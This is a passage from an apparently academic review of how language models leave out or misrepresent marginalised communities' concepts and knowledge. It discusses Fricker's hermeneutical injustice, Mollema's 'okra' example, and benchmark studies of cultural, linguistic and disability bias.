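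Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, replied that she had meant the intersection, which contains only the concepts that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. The wind is not among them, even though a whole community relies on it every year. Fricker was writing about social experience, which includes the working year the family organises around the wind, though not the breeding season of a fish.

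She places such cases midway along her continuum. One of her examples comes from Mike and Trevor Phillips, writing about the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White Britons thought about whether to accept or reject the newcomers. The Phillipses recall that they never took hostility as "rejection", because they were already citizens and did not believe that Britain had the choice. They used the idea of a black British citizen every day, long before most white Britons had it.

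Goetze distinguishes two harms that such gaps can cause: a cognitive harm, when a person cannot understand her own experience, and a communicative harm, when she understands it but cannot get it across. He treats both as forms of one wrong, in which an important experience is unintelligible when it matters. He takes one case from Fricker's book, that of Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican who blamed herself for her depression after her son's birth. A friend took her to a feminist seminar, where she learned about postpartum depression. Other women already had the concept, but nobody had told her. A student can likewise lack a concept that others in her own community have. A cousin of Teresa's who grew up inland might never have heard the wind's name, and she might well put her question to a chatbot.

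### When outsiders refuse a concept

Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, returns to the trial of Tom Robinson to describe a fault that she thinks Fricker's analysis misses. People in dominant positions sometimes refuse to acknowledge the tools that marginalised people have developed for understanding the world. Pohlhaus calls this wilful hermeneutical ignorance. The corresponding wrong to the speaker is contributory injustice, which Dotson added to Fricker's two forms of epistemic injustice. The speaker's contribution is lost because the hearer keeps using concepts that do not suit it, although better ones are available. Donnelly, in *Epistemic Injustice in White Academic Feminism*, argues that white feminist academics show this ignorance towards the work of women of colour and that contributory injustice results. Berenstain makes much the same complaint about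 Fricker.

Teresa would suffer contributory injustice if her teacher listened to her explain the wind and still insisted on a month because he does not count the names of winds as science. A teacher who has never heard of the wind is not refusing to use her concept. A teacher who looks into it and finds good evidence that the fish do not respond to the wind is not refusing either, since taking a concept seriously includes being willing to find that it does not work.

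Fricker accepts that such refusals happen but thinks they usually involve a different kind of ignorance. In hermeneutical injustice, shared concepts are missing, and the uncomprehending hearer is usually not to blame. She contrasts this with what the philosopher Charles Mills called "white ignorance", a motivated failure to grasp facts about race, in which people generally have the concepts but do not apply them. For example, British films about the Second World War left out the black Caribbean and African soldiers who fought in it, though viewers had the concepts to understand that these men had served. The two kinds of ignorance overlap when a dominant group has an interest in keeping the concept itself out of shared use.

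Fricker's distinction also applies to chatbot answers. If an answer about the war omitted those soldiers, one more sentence would supply the missing fact. Leaving the wind out of an answer about spawning is harder to fix, because considering the wind changes what the question should be.

A language model cannot be wilfully ignorant because it has no interests to protect. Its developers can, but only after they have seen evidence that it misrepresents a marginalised group. Kay and colleagues warn that people who build and oversee AI may leave such a misrepresentation uncorrected even after seeing this evidence.

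A community may also prefer to keep its concepts to itself. Fricker quotes the novelist Alice Walker, who grew up under segregation in the American South. Walker's parents taught their children to see white people as "very stunted" and discussed them as if they were the weather. Explaining this to white neighbours would have been pointless at best and possibly dangerous. The absence of a concept from a model's answers therefore does not by itself show that anyone has wronged the people who use that concept.

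### Misportrayal and unequal service

Kay and colleagues use the term generative hermeneutical ignorance for cases where a model erases or misportrays a group because it lacks the cultural understanding to represent that group. Their example is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney, in which a time traveller takes group selfies with people of the past. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztec warriors. Some of the smiling probably comes from the request, since people usually smile in selfies, but the conquistadors' smiles are harder to excuse on those grounds. A chatbot would misportray Teresa's family in a similar way if it described them as superstitious people who consult the wind because they have no calendar.

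De Proost and Pozzi (2023), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice*, raised a related worry about chatbots in psychotherapy. They argued that whatever part of a patient's experience does not fit the system's categories goes unacknowledged, and may then remain unintelligible to the therapist who takes over and to the patient herself. They were describing systems with limited, predetermined responses. A current language model has no fixed list of responses, and a patient can explain an unfamiliar idea to it in her own words. But she has to know that the idea needs explaining, and she may not know this if she is struggling to understand her own experience.

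Hermeneutical access injustice, another of Kay and colleagues' terms, occurs when generative AI gives people unequal access to information because of who they are. Teresa would face it if she asked about the fish in her family's language and got a vaguer or less accurate answer than a classmate who asked in the national language. Kay and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, in different languages, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. The average figure for a strike on alleged Kurdish fighters was lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, and the average for Israeli airstrikes was lower in Hebrew than in Arabic.

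These results show that the language of a question can change the answer. But they are a strange example of marginalised people getting worse information, because in both comparisons, people who asked in the language of the side that carried out the strike got the lower count. A better example, also in Kay and colleagues' paper, is that African American users had difficulty controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke.

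Of the four situations, access injustice is the least closely connected to Fricker's idea, because it can occur when no concept is missing. A student who gets a garbled explanation of photosynthesis in her own language has received a bad service, which is unfair because students who use other languages get a good one.

### Mollema's argument for erasure

Mollema argues that language models may also cause communities to lose concepts they already have, which none of these situations requires. He calls this process generative hermeneutical erasure and describes it as the automation of "epistemicide", the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos's word for making other ways of knowing impossible. Colonisers knowingly imposed their own concepts and devalued those of the people they ruled. Mollema does not accuse AI companies of the same intention, and his "epistemic colonization" is partly a metaphor.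 He claims that models prolong the effects of colonial rule whether or not anyone means them to.

The argument starts from *On Certainty*, where Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that people can doubt some things only because other things stand fast for them. Someone can wonder whether she left her keys at work while taking for granted that she has hands. Wittgenstein compared what stands fast to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. Mollema follows the philosopher Camila Lobo in applying this to concepts. Before "sexual harassment" stood fast as the name of a serious wrong, women lacked the hinge concept they needed to make a complaint. Lobo calls the result epistemic silence.

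The women in Lobo's example had not yet acquired a concept. Mollema thinks a community can become equally unable to express its experience by losing one. On his account, this could happen because English and Western ideas dominate the text that models learn from, so a concept that only one community uses seldom comes up in their default answers. The answers also seem objective because they read as if they came from no particular standpoint. As people take more of their questions to chatbots, explanations in the dominant framework displace local ones. People gradually stop taking the local concepts for granted, and eventually they can no longer use them to make sense of their experience. Mollema sees a particular danger in AI tutors, because they influence the terms in which people think as well as what they know.

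### Okra and the default answer

Mollema's main example comes from the Akan people of Ghana. In Akan thought, the *okra* is what gives life to the body, and the *sunsum* is an activating principle in the person. *Mogya* is blood, understood as the social nature of a human being, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance that a father passes to his children. On 7 July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings and how fatherhood shapes children. He reports that no answer mentioned any of the four concepts, which he attributes to the dominance of Western biology, Christianity and popular culture.

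ChatGPT may have had the information. Mollema accepts that a language model can define these words, and *ntoro* has a Wikipedia article. But the question "What gives life to the body?" does not mention the Akan, so ChatGPT is far more likely to reply with a paragraph about oxygen and the heart. Even a direct request needs careful wording, since "What is okra?" will probably produce an answer about the vegetable.

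A model's retrievable knowledge is what it can supply when a prompt asks for it, and its default knowledge is what it uses without being asked. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) measures a version of this difference by comparing English questions that state the cultural context with questions in the local language that do not. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests what multilingual models assume when a question doesn't state the place. It covers only facts, not cultural values or moral norms, so a model could do well on such a test and still never use the idea of *okra*.

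Mollema also gives an example of a different problem. When reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, it replied that it could not answer. The knowledge could not even be retrieved in that exchange, presumably because somebody had decided to block it, and whoever did so could lift the block, whereas nobody had to decide to leave *okra* out of an answer about the body.

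The default answer matters most to people who do not know there is anything else to ask for. An Akan grandmother can ask a chatbot about the *okra* and correct its mistakes. Her granddaughter, if she has never heard the word, will read about oxygen and have no reason to ask again. Likewise, Teresa's inland cousin would not know to ask, as Teresa can, whether the spawning depends on the wind.

### Every answer needs some framework

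Mollema does not think that ChatGPT should answer along Akan lines by default. To answer "What gives life to the body?", ChatGPT has to treat it as a question about physiology, religion or something else. A survey of the world's traditions would be little use to a pupil preparing for a biology test. If the question is about physiology, the *okra* does not compete with oxygen as an answer.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, agree that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. They object when a term has several legitimate meanings and the model's choice cuts short the discussion in which people would compare them. One of their examples is a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot that answered questions about *The Great Gatsby* as Gatsby. When asked, it said that the green light at the end of Daisy's dock represented his yearning for the past and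 his hope of reuniting with her. This is a respectable reading, but the chatbot presented it as settled, when the point of the lesson is for students to work out a reading themselves.

Teachers and textbook writers also choose interpretations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. A model applies the same tendency to an enormous number of questions. Its users often treat the reply as the final answer, but are perhaps more likely to treat a person's reply as material for their own thinking. And institutions usually settle meanings through recognisable procedures, with authors whom people can challenge. These are good reasons, but a national textbook also reaches every pupil in the country, and few pupils argue with it. The difference between a chatbot and a school is therefore smaller than it first appears, and an Akan child may already have met the purely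 biological answer in class.

If any answer must use some framework, objecting to one answer means claiming that a different one would have been better. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, include this comparison in their definition of erasure, by which an output erases something when it gives it less emphasis than a better alternative would. The alternative is better because it does less to reproduce an unjust pattern. They say that Mollema identifies both the target, non-Western ways of making sense of things, and the unjust pattern, a history of conceptual domination, but they find it unclear what a better answer would look like. They credit him with facing this difficulty and urge researchers to describe alternatives as well as they can.

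In both examples, the chatbot could acknowledge what its answer leaves out. ChatGPT could state that it is giving the biological account and that other traditions, including the Akan, understand life differently. Teresa's chatbot could add that the season varies from coast to coast and that local fishers may track it by signs other than the date. It could say this without knowing the wind's name, and the extra sentence would give her cousin a reason to ring her aunt. A committed pluralist would want more than this, since biology would still supply the main answer and other traditions would get only a brief mention.

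### Asking for another framework

Users who dislike a model's default answer can ask for another, but Mollema replies that they must already have the relevant knowledge to do so, because models offer other views only when pressed. This reply is strong for the granddaughter but much weaker for the grandmother. Asking can also make answers worse, even for people who know what to ask for. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, prompts that named the culture produced more stereotypical answers than prompts that left it implicit, so someone who asks for an Akan answer may get a clichéd one.

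Developers can change what a model draws on, so that users no longer have to ask. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, did this with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, where same-sex marriage has been legal since 2019 but hostility continues, especially online. After interviewing ten people and holding design workshops with eight, they built Queerbot, a chatbot that looks up relevant material before it replies, so that users can find and apply ideas their community has already worked out. Eleven people tried it in evaluation sessions, and Chen and colleagues report that it helped them reinterpret hostile posts and explore their identities.

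Queerbot did for these users roughly what Wendy Sanford's friend did for her. Three sessions with eleven people cannot establish a lasting effect, and the result does not transfer to a general chatbot whose developers have made no such effort. But it is evidence that language models can pass on a marginalised group's concepts, not only wear them down, if someone who knows the concepts helps build the tool.

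### From a missing word to a lost concept

Mollema also considers the objection that dominant and marginalised groups share much of their knowledge. For example, drivers everywhere know what to do when the fuel gauge points to "E". He replies that models reinforce this knowledge because it is common, and that they suppress the differences between cultures. The reply is sound, but it makes his prediction harder to check, because the concepts most at risk are those that people seldom write down, and written records would show little of their decline.

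The Akan example shows how a chatbot answered on one day in 2025, but "erasure" is a prediction about what will happen to people. For it to come true, Akan people would have to take questions of this kind to chatbots and accept the answers instead of listening to their relatives. The example provides no evidence that they do any of this. Mollema concludes cautiously that the knowledge Akan ontology makes possible "may be suppressed and erased", and he calls for empirical research on marginalised communities.

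Other parts of the argument are better supported. Mollema cites research in which ChatGPT's answers resembled those of people in rich Western countries, which supports his account of the default. The colonial history is not in doubt either. He needs it to show that a loss would be unjust, because a loss wrongs nobody when a community gives up an idea it has come to think mistaken.

Mollema does not address a difficulty that Wittgenstein's hinges create for the prediction. People do not give up what stands fast for them when they hear a different answer. An adult who is certain of the *okra* will probably conclude that the chatbot has left something out, just as Teresa's family would if it told them the fish spawn after March. Children are more vulnerable, because they acquire such certainties by growing up among people who act on them. If erasure happens, it will probably happen between generations,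 as children ask a chatbot what they would once have asked a grandparent.

A change of that kind would take decades to show, and schooling in English and migration to cities may also contribute to it. To isolate the effect of chatbots, researchers would have to follow similar families, some who use them heavily and some who hardly use them. Asking the children to define *okra* would not show whether they still use the concept. A child might retrieve a perfect definition in an exam, as ChatGPT can, and never think of the word when someone is born or dies.

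## What tests show about whose knowledge models leave out

Language models can leave out a community's knowledge in several ways. A model may lack a fact, so that it gives the wrong spawning season for Teresa's coast even when she names the coast. It may have the facts but portray people by stereotype, for instance by making every fisherman in its stories poor and superstitious. Or, as with the *okra*, it may be able to explain the wind when asked but answer in months by default.

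Researchers test for missing facts, stereotypes and defaults in different ways. To find missing facts, they ask questions with known answers and count the errors. To find stereotypes, they change one detail of a prompt, such as a name, and compare the results, as Tan and colleagues did with feedback on essays. Defaults are the hardest to test because the prompt must not mention the community, and researchers have to decide what a good answer would include before they can judge what is missing.

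### Wrong facts about Brazilian musicians

Franco (2026), in *Que Brasil a IA conhece?*, published on the Brazilian portal iG on 3 December 2026, reported that AI tools make mistakes about Indigenous peoples and gave the example of a chatbot that had taken an artist for a musician. The article's tags include Instituto Alana, a Brazilian children's rights organisation, and the example matches a mistake found in research done for the institute. In that research, *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais*, Silva (2025) asked chatbots for an Indigenous musician from each Brazilian state, and Meta AI offered Daiara Tukano, a visual artist, for Tocantins. The iG story is almost certainly based on this study, whose tests date from September and October 2025, more than a year earlier.

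Two Brazilian laws, passed in 2003 and 2008, require schools to teach Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous history and culture. To find out whether chatbots hinder these laws, Silva tested seven services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, DeepSeek and two Brazilian ones, Maritaca AI and Amazônia IA. He ran each prompt five times on each service, for 35 answers per prompt. One prompt asked for a list of musicians, one from every state, for a secondary-school activity. Other versions asked for Black or Indigenous musicians. A separate set asked for a lesson plan on careers with one Brazilian professional as an example.

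| Group named in the prompt | Lists of musicians with at least one error | Highest regional rate of "none found" | Different professionals in 35 lesson plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% | 23 |
| Black | 87.5% | 34% (South) | 20 |
| Indigenous | 98% | 29% (North and South) | 8 |

Instituto Alana's summary of the study, *O algoritmo que discrimina* (2026), rounds the figure for Indigenous musicians up to 100 per cent, although Silva found one answer with no explicit error.

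The error rates give the share of lists with at least one wrong entry. Brazil has 26 states and a federal district, so a full list of musicians has 27 entries. If a service got one entry in twenty wrong, at random, about three lists in four would contain a mistake (1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75). Silva's regional figures suggest that mistakes were more common than one in twenty. Even when the prompt named no group, more than half of the answers contained an error for every region except the Southeast, home of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, where the figure was 37 per cent.

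The comparison between groups is less reliable. A service that can pick any musician from a state will pick a famous one, but it has fewer Indigenous musicians to choose from, and a well-informed Brazilian would also make more mistakes about them. Silva did not test people on the same task, so nobody knows how much of the rise from 77 to 98 per cent comes from the models and how much from the difficulty of the question.

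"None found", which he also treats as a kind of error, is often better than a wrong answer. A teacher who reads that a service found nobody in Amapá knows she has to look elsewhere, but she has no such warning when it says that Banda Eva, a band from Bahia, comes from Santa Catarina. Amazônia IA's explanation for its gaps is harder to excuse. Its answer presented a shortage of data as a fact by stating that not every state has recognised Indigenous artists, and an Indigenous pupil in one of the missing states might well believe it.

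Many pupils may read such answers. Instituto Alana cites a 2024 survey in which 37 per cent of Brazilian students, and 70 per cent of those in upper secondary school, used generative AI for school research. Only 19 per cent of the students who used it had received any guidance from teachers.

### Languages with many speakers and few web pages

Language models lack some facts because people discuss them in languages that barely appear online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms that supply training data, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a great deal. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* measures this mismatch for 7,613 languages. It scores each language's vitality, based on its number of first-language speakers and whether parents still pass it on, and its digital presence, based on 159 billion web pages, 64 million Wikipedia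 articles and several archives. The mismatch is digital presence minus vitality, which is negative for languages like Javanese.

The paper calls about 2,000 languages, 27 per cent of the total, "Invisible Giants" and describes each as having millions of speakers. Its method does not support that description, because a language belongs to the group if it is above the median for vitality and below the median for digital presence. Most of the world's languages are small, so one with far fewer than a million speakers can qualify. The finding that the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text still holds. The web data date from November 2023, and the paper tested no models, so it shows what text they had to learn from but not how well they learned the languages.

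In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about Igbo life and put them to eight models in English and in Igbo, which about 30 million people speak in southern Nigeria. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 99.0 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly in English but only 46.1 per cent in Igbo. Guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4o mini scored 7.1 percentage points lower in Igbo than in English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 1.1 points lower. A shortage of text in a language therefore affects some models far more than others, and a student who asks in Igbo may get good or very poor answers depending on which app she uses.

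More material in a language does not remove every problem. Bengali has over 260 million speakers. For *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) found 19 public datasets for training programs that rate Bengali text as positive or negative, and used them to train 38 such programs from two older language models. Of these programs, 61 per cent gave significantly higher ratings to sentences about men, and 24 per cent to sentences about women. The programs built on BanglaBERT, a model made for Bengali, were generally less biased than those built on a multilingual model. The gender, religion and nationality of the people who made a dataset did not significantly predict its bias. Rating programs are much simpler than chatbots, but this result gives reason not to assume that a tool will be fair to a community because its members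 built it.

### How models portray people

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, looked for stereotypes by changing the name at the start of a story. They chose twelve names that suggest different South African communities and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to finish two stories about each. In one story the character gets out of bed, and in the other the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family. They also asked each chatbot four questions about economic development. Between September 2025 and February 2026 they collected 112 outputs, 96 of which were stories.

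Two of the names were the researchers' own. One of these researchers, Nompilo Tshuma, is an academic at Stellenbosch University. In Grok's story, the character with her name has no career or plans. She feels a "familiar weight in her chest" and hears a rooster and a neighbour's old pickup truck, and the plot centres on a text message from a former lover. Grok's Schalk, whose name suggests an Afrikaner man, has a full bursary to study mechanical engineering at Stellenbosch and a schedule for the coming year.

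McKenna and Tshuma report similar differences between characters in the stories from all four chatbots. Characters with Black African names tended to come from poor areas, owe their chances to their family's sacrifices and hope for something better. White characters moved through institutions that were already open to them. The chatbots described women through their feelings and relationships, and men through their plans. They call the bias insidious because the stories are sympathetic and often well written, so few readers would object to any one of them.

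McKenna and Tshuma's evidence does not fully support a conclusion about race. The passages they quote about Nompilo and Schalk may come from different prompts, since Schalk has just finished school and Nompilo seems to be starting an ordinary day. A story about exam results is more likely to include plans than one about getting up. The two characters also differ in gender. McKenna and Tshuma describe Mthokozisi Sithole, a character in another story, as defined by the weight of his circumstances, but he carries a notebook with a business idea and lists of goals, which another reader might have counted as plans.

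McKenna and Tshuma describe their study as small and exploratory, and its findings as suggestive rather than definitive. They mostly used free versions of the chatbots and ran no statistical test. They had 40 stories about characters with Black African names and 24 about characters with Afrikaner men's names. They could have strengthened the comparison by having someone who could not see the names count how many characters in each group had a job, a university place or a plan for the year.

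Even a clear difference in such a count would be open to dispute. Apartheid left Black South Africans poorer on average, so a story about a poor Black family is not false. The harm comes from repeating the same kind of story, because a student called Nompilo whose parents are lawyers would never read about anyone like herself. A measure of variety would capture this better than an average, and Silva's lesson plans on careers provide one. The 35 answers about Black professionals named 20 different people, while the 35 about Indigenous professionals named eight, although the two prompts were worded almost identically. Some of the Black professionals named were long dead, such as Zumbi dos Palmares, who led a seventeenth-century community of people who had escaped slavery. He is an odd choice for a lesson on careers of the future, though the prompt may have encouraged it by also asking about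 contributions to Brazilian history.

One of McKenna and Tshuma's results suggests that a stereotype can be a model's default rather than the limit of what it can write. When they gave ChatGPT the name Sioux McKenna without any context, the character lived in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park and saw a mysterious man in her dreams. When McKenna logged in and tried again, the character became a higher-education researcher in Makhanda who drinks rooibos tea.

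### What happens when a student mentions a disability

Disabled students face a related problem, because other people often decide what they can do and what counts as knowledge about their lives. In *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education*, Tali Otmani (2026) argues that generative AI marginalises these students by reducing them to stereotypes and by leaving them out of its design. She connects this to training data that are mostly English and Western. Her argument is theoretical and draws on education and disability studies, but other researchers have tested parts of it.

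In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel tested 21 models on pairs of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned a disability. The questions covered nine types of disability and six areas of life. Answers to the questions that mentioned a disability tended to contain more factual errors and stereotypes and to have a more negative tone. Since both questions in a pair asked for the same thing, a lack of information about disability cannot be the whole explanation.

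*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) applies the same method to advanced questions. For example, it asks models to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the price of a financial option, with and without the opening sentence "I use a screen reader" (software that reads text aloud to people who cannot see it). When that sentence was included, models frequently dropped the formal mathematics, so the label lowered the level of the answer, as it did with the essay feedback. The paper calls this epistemic infantilisation and measures it by how much technical content disappears when the question, settings and length limit stay the same. Screen readers handle some formulas badly, so using fewer symbols may be meant to make the answer more accessible. But the user still needs the derivation, with formulas in a format her software can read.

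Stereotypes can also be flattering. In *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher had models write social media posts as disabled people and compared them with real posts from disability forums on Reddit. The models' posts were too positive and idealised. A student who relied on them for a sociology essay would miss much of what disabled people say to one another when they are tired, bored or angry.

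In *DisaBench*, by Kim, Tanase and Mallon, four evaluators with personal experience of disability labelled harms in 525 answers, using twelve categories that disabled people had helped to write. The rate of harm varied sharply between types of disability, so a single score for "disability" can hide large differences. All these tests examine how models treat or describe disabled people. Tali Otmani's concern is closer to whether models also leave out what disabled people know, such as which routes through a city work in a wheelchair, and that would need a different test.

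### What models answer when nobody names a culture

Silva's test of defaults is the simplest described here. He asked the services for five interesting mathematical objects, instruments or constructions to show a sixth-grade class in Brazil. The answers included the abacus, the Chinese tangram puzzle, the Fibonacci spiral and the balance scale. None of the 35 answers presented an object as African, Afro-Brazilian or Indigenous. A few mentioned the pyramids of Egypt without saying that Egypt is in Africa. If the answers were independent and one in ten included such an object, 35 answers without one would occur only about once in 40 attempts, so the true rate was probably very low.

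When the prompt asked for African or Indigenous examples, the services supplied them, so the first result reflected their defaults. But the examples contained errors. Amazônia IA described a traditional straw toy that does not exist. Maritaca AI suggested teaching measurement with the weights that traders in colonial Brazil used for gold and, "unfortunately", for enslaved people.

In the previous section, Liu and colleagues asked critics of a default answer to describe a better one. Brazilian law helps here because it requires schools to include Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous culture throughout the curriculum. Not every list of five objects has to reflect that requirement, but some should. The Ishango bone, a notched bone from central Africa that many people regard as an early counting tool, would have suited the lesson as well as the Rubik's cube that one answer included.

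McKenna and Tshuma's questions about development also test what chatbots say by default. One question was "What is the difference between the 'developed world' and the 'underdeveloped world'?" All four chatbots cautioned that these terms are too simple, then compared countries by income, infrastructure, life expectancy and literacy. None gave the explanation that the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney published in 1972, that colonial powers made Africa underdeveloped by extracting its wealth. None mentioned Samir Amin or Frantz Fanon. In the 16 answers to all four questions, McKenna and Tshuma found one reference to the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, who argues that aid keeps African countries dependent. Claude gave that answer, and mentioned her only as evidence that people disagree about aid.

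The omission matters more for some questions than for others. Someone who asks what "underdeveloped" means should learn that, according to a famous theory, underdevelopment is something colonisers did, and one sentence would be enough. The omission matters less when someone asks what developing countries need, because that is a request for recommendations, and many African economists would also begin with good government, roads and schools. Southern thinkers also don't share one framework. Rodney was a Marxist, while Moyo recommends trade and private investment. A fair answer would have to explain their disagreement as well as name them.

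McKenna and Tshuma suggest that African thought is too rare in the training data to appear in models' answers. They also acknowledge that models can write about African thinkers on request, which makes a complete lack of data unlikely. Students who do not know what to ask for receive the kind of answer one might expect from the World Bank, so the omission matters most to them, as with the *okra*.

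Larger studies approach defaults through surveys of values. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs*, describes work by Sukiennik and colleagues, who compared ten models with survey results from 20 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States, and this was true even of models from other countries. Zaghouani proposes measuring the distance with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

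D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ m)

Here p is the share of people in a country who give a particular answer, m is the share of the model's responses that give it, and Σ means adding up the results for all possible answers. If the two sets of shares are identical, D is zero. Suppose that 80 per cent of people agree with a statement and 20 per cent disagree. A model that agrees half the time scores about 0.19. A model that agrees 98 per cent of the time nearly always gives the majority's answer, but it scores about 0.30, which is worse, because it almost never gives the minority's answer. This makes D a good measure of omission.

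However, a survey can record only the answers its designers offered. It also treats a country as one population, so a model could match Brazil's national average perfectly and still fail to reflect any of the ways Indigenous Brazilians' views differ from it.

### What a multiple-choice score misses

Uzor and colleagues asked every question in two formats, so their study helps to judge tests as well as models. The questions cover family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and manners. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are typical mistakes, such as a Western assumption, another people's custom or a generalisation about Africa. In the open version, the model has to explain the answer in two to four sentences.

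Some of the multiple-choice scores in English were almost perfect, with AfriqueQwen, a model trained for African languages, getting 99.5 per cent. But when people evaluated the open answers to 59 of the questions, they found most models' explanations seriously lacking in accuracy and cultural depth. The explanations were already weak in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made the language worse. Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice lets pattern-matching pass for understanding. A test-taker who had never heard of a kola nut could discard the Western option and the vague one about Africa, then choose whichever remaining option sounded most Igbo.

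Multiple-choice tests have a deeper limitation when the subject is a way of knowing, because the options supply the framework in advance. If a question about Teresa's fish listed the wind as option C, a model might choose it and score a point, though it would never have mentioned the wind unprompted. A score also doesn't show how people in a community learned something, whom they would ask if unsure, or what would change their minds.

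A multiple-choice question needs one correct answer, so when native speakers could not agree on a question, Uzor and colleagues changed or dropped it. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes subjects on which Igbo people differ.

Who writes the questions matters as much as the format. Uzor and colleagues found that an earlier international benchmark included a question about the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate it. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) has 3,471 questions about India in 20 languages. AI agents helped write the questions, and people checked them. Because the questions are the same in every language, the benchmark can show whether a model answers correctly in one language and not in another, but not what speakers of each language would have chosen to ask. For the Indian health benchmark in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*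 (Hamna, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), community members and local organisations helped decide what to ask and how to score the answers.

Open answers take a lot of work to mark, so Uzor and colleagues tried using language models as judges. The models' ratings matched people's on the quality of the language, but the models failed to assess whether the answers were true to Igbo culture. This would be expected if the judging model has the same gaps as the model it marks. Automated marking is less risky for short factual questions with known answers, such as those in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*. The Inter-American Development Bank's *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas*, an evaluation of AI in Indigenous languages of the Americas, relied on interpreters of languages such as Náhuatl.

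Test conditions can create apparent gaps in a model's knowledge. Uzor and colleagues limited the length of each response, and GPT-OSS 20B often reached the limit while still reasoning, before it gave an answer. About 60 per cent of its multiple-choice responses were blank and counted as wrong. When a larger version of the model had the same problem, the researchers repeated the questions it had left blank with a higher limit and got a valid choice every time.

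### Which gaps have narrowed

Researchers would have to give the same test to older and newer models to show that a gap has narrowed, but these studies mostly tested each model once. They also tested models that companies have since replaced. Silva's tests in autumn 2025 used GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among others, and McKenna and Tshuma collected their last outputs in February 2026. Uzor and colleagues published in October 2026, but the commercial models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were well behind the best models by then.

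With that caution, the gap between languages looks the most likely to have narrowed. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost as well in Igbo as in English on multiple-choice questions, and it was the only model whose cultural knowledge improved when prompted in Igbo. Chatbots should also leave out fewer facts as they search the web more often. Silva noticed that some services searched more when a prompt named a racial or ethnic group, although those answers could take over ten times as long. Searching would help a pupil looking for an Indigenous musician more than it would help Teresa, because it cannot find what nobody has put online.

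There is less reason to expect models' default answers to improve. Web search does little to change them, because a model that treats a question as complete is unlikely to search for another framework. Better translation would not solve the problem either, since the explanations that Uzor and colleagues collected were already thin in English. The caveats in the answers about development suggest that training has taught models to mention that a framework is disputed, without leading them to use the alternatives. Silva published all his prompts, so anyone can repeat the mathematics test on a current chatbot in a few minutes and check whether it mentions the Ishango bone.

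## What using language models does to students' expression and judgement

If an AI writing tool suggests Christmas to an Indian student who is describing her favourite festival, she can ignore it and write about Diwali. The tests in the previous section measured what models produce, but the effect on students depends on how they respond to it. A student may accept the model's words because that is quicker than writing her own, she may come to believe them, or she may keep her own view but leave it out of what she hands in. All three responses can lead to the same essay, so studies that look only at finished texts have trouble telling them apart.

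### An experiment with Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on expression. The researchers recruited 118 adults through Prolific, a website where people do online tasks for pay; 60 had lived all their lives in India and 58 in the United States. They took part as online workers rather than as students, and 85 per cent of the Indians already had a university degree. Each person wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words: one each about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, plus an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

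Fifty-three people wrote alone, and the other 65 had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. Whenever these writers paused for a tenth of a second, the program fetched a suggestion of up to ten words and displayed it in grey after their text. They could accept it with the tab key or keep typing. The researchers gave the model the topic but not the writer's country. For Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. In a preliminary check, it switched to Indian suggestions once the text included Indian context. Autocomplete users can't ask for a different framework, as chatbot users can, so they have to keep typing until the suggestions improve.

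Agarwal and colleagues measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from accepted suggestions. This share averaged 53% for Indians and 42% for Americans, even though participants as a whole accepted only one suggestion in eight. Suggestions appeared constantly, and five or six accepted ones can fill much of a 50-word essay. The Indians may have relied on the model more because most were writing in a second language, or because they trusted AI more. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

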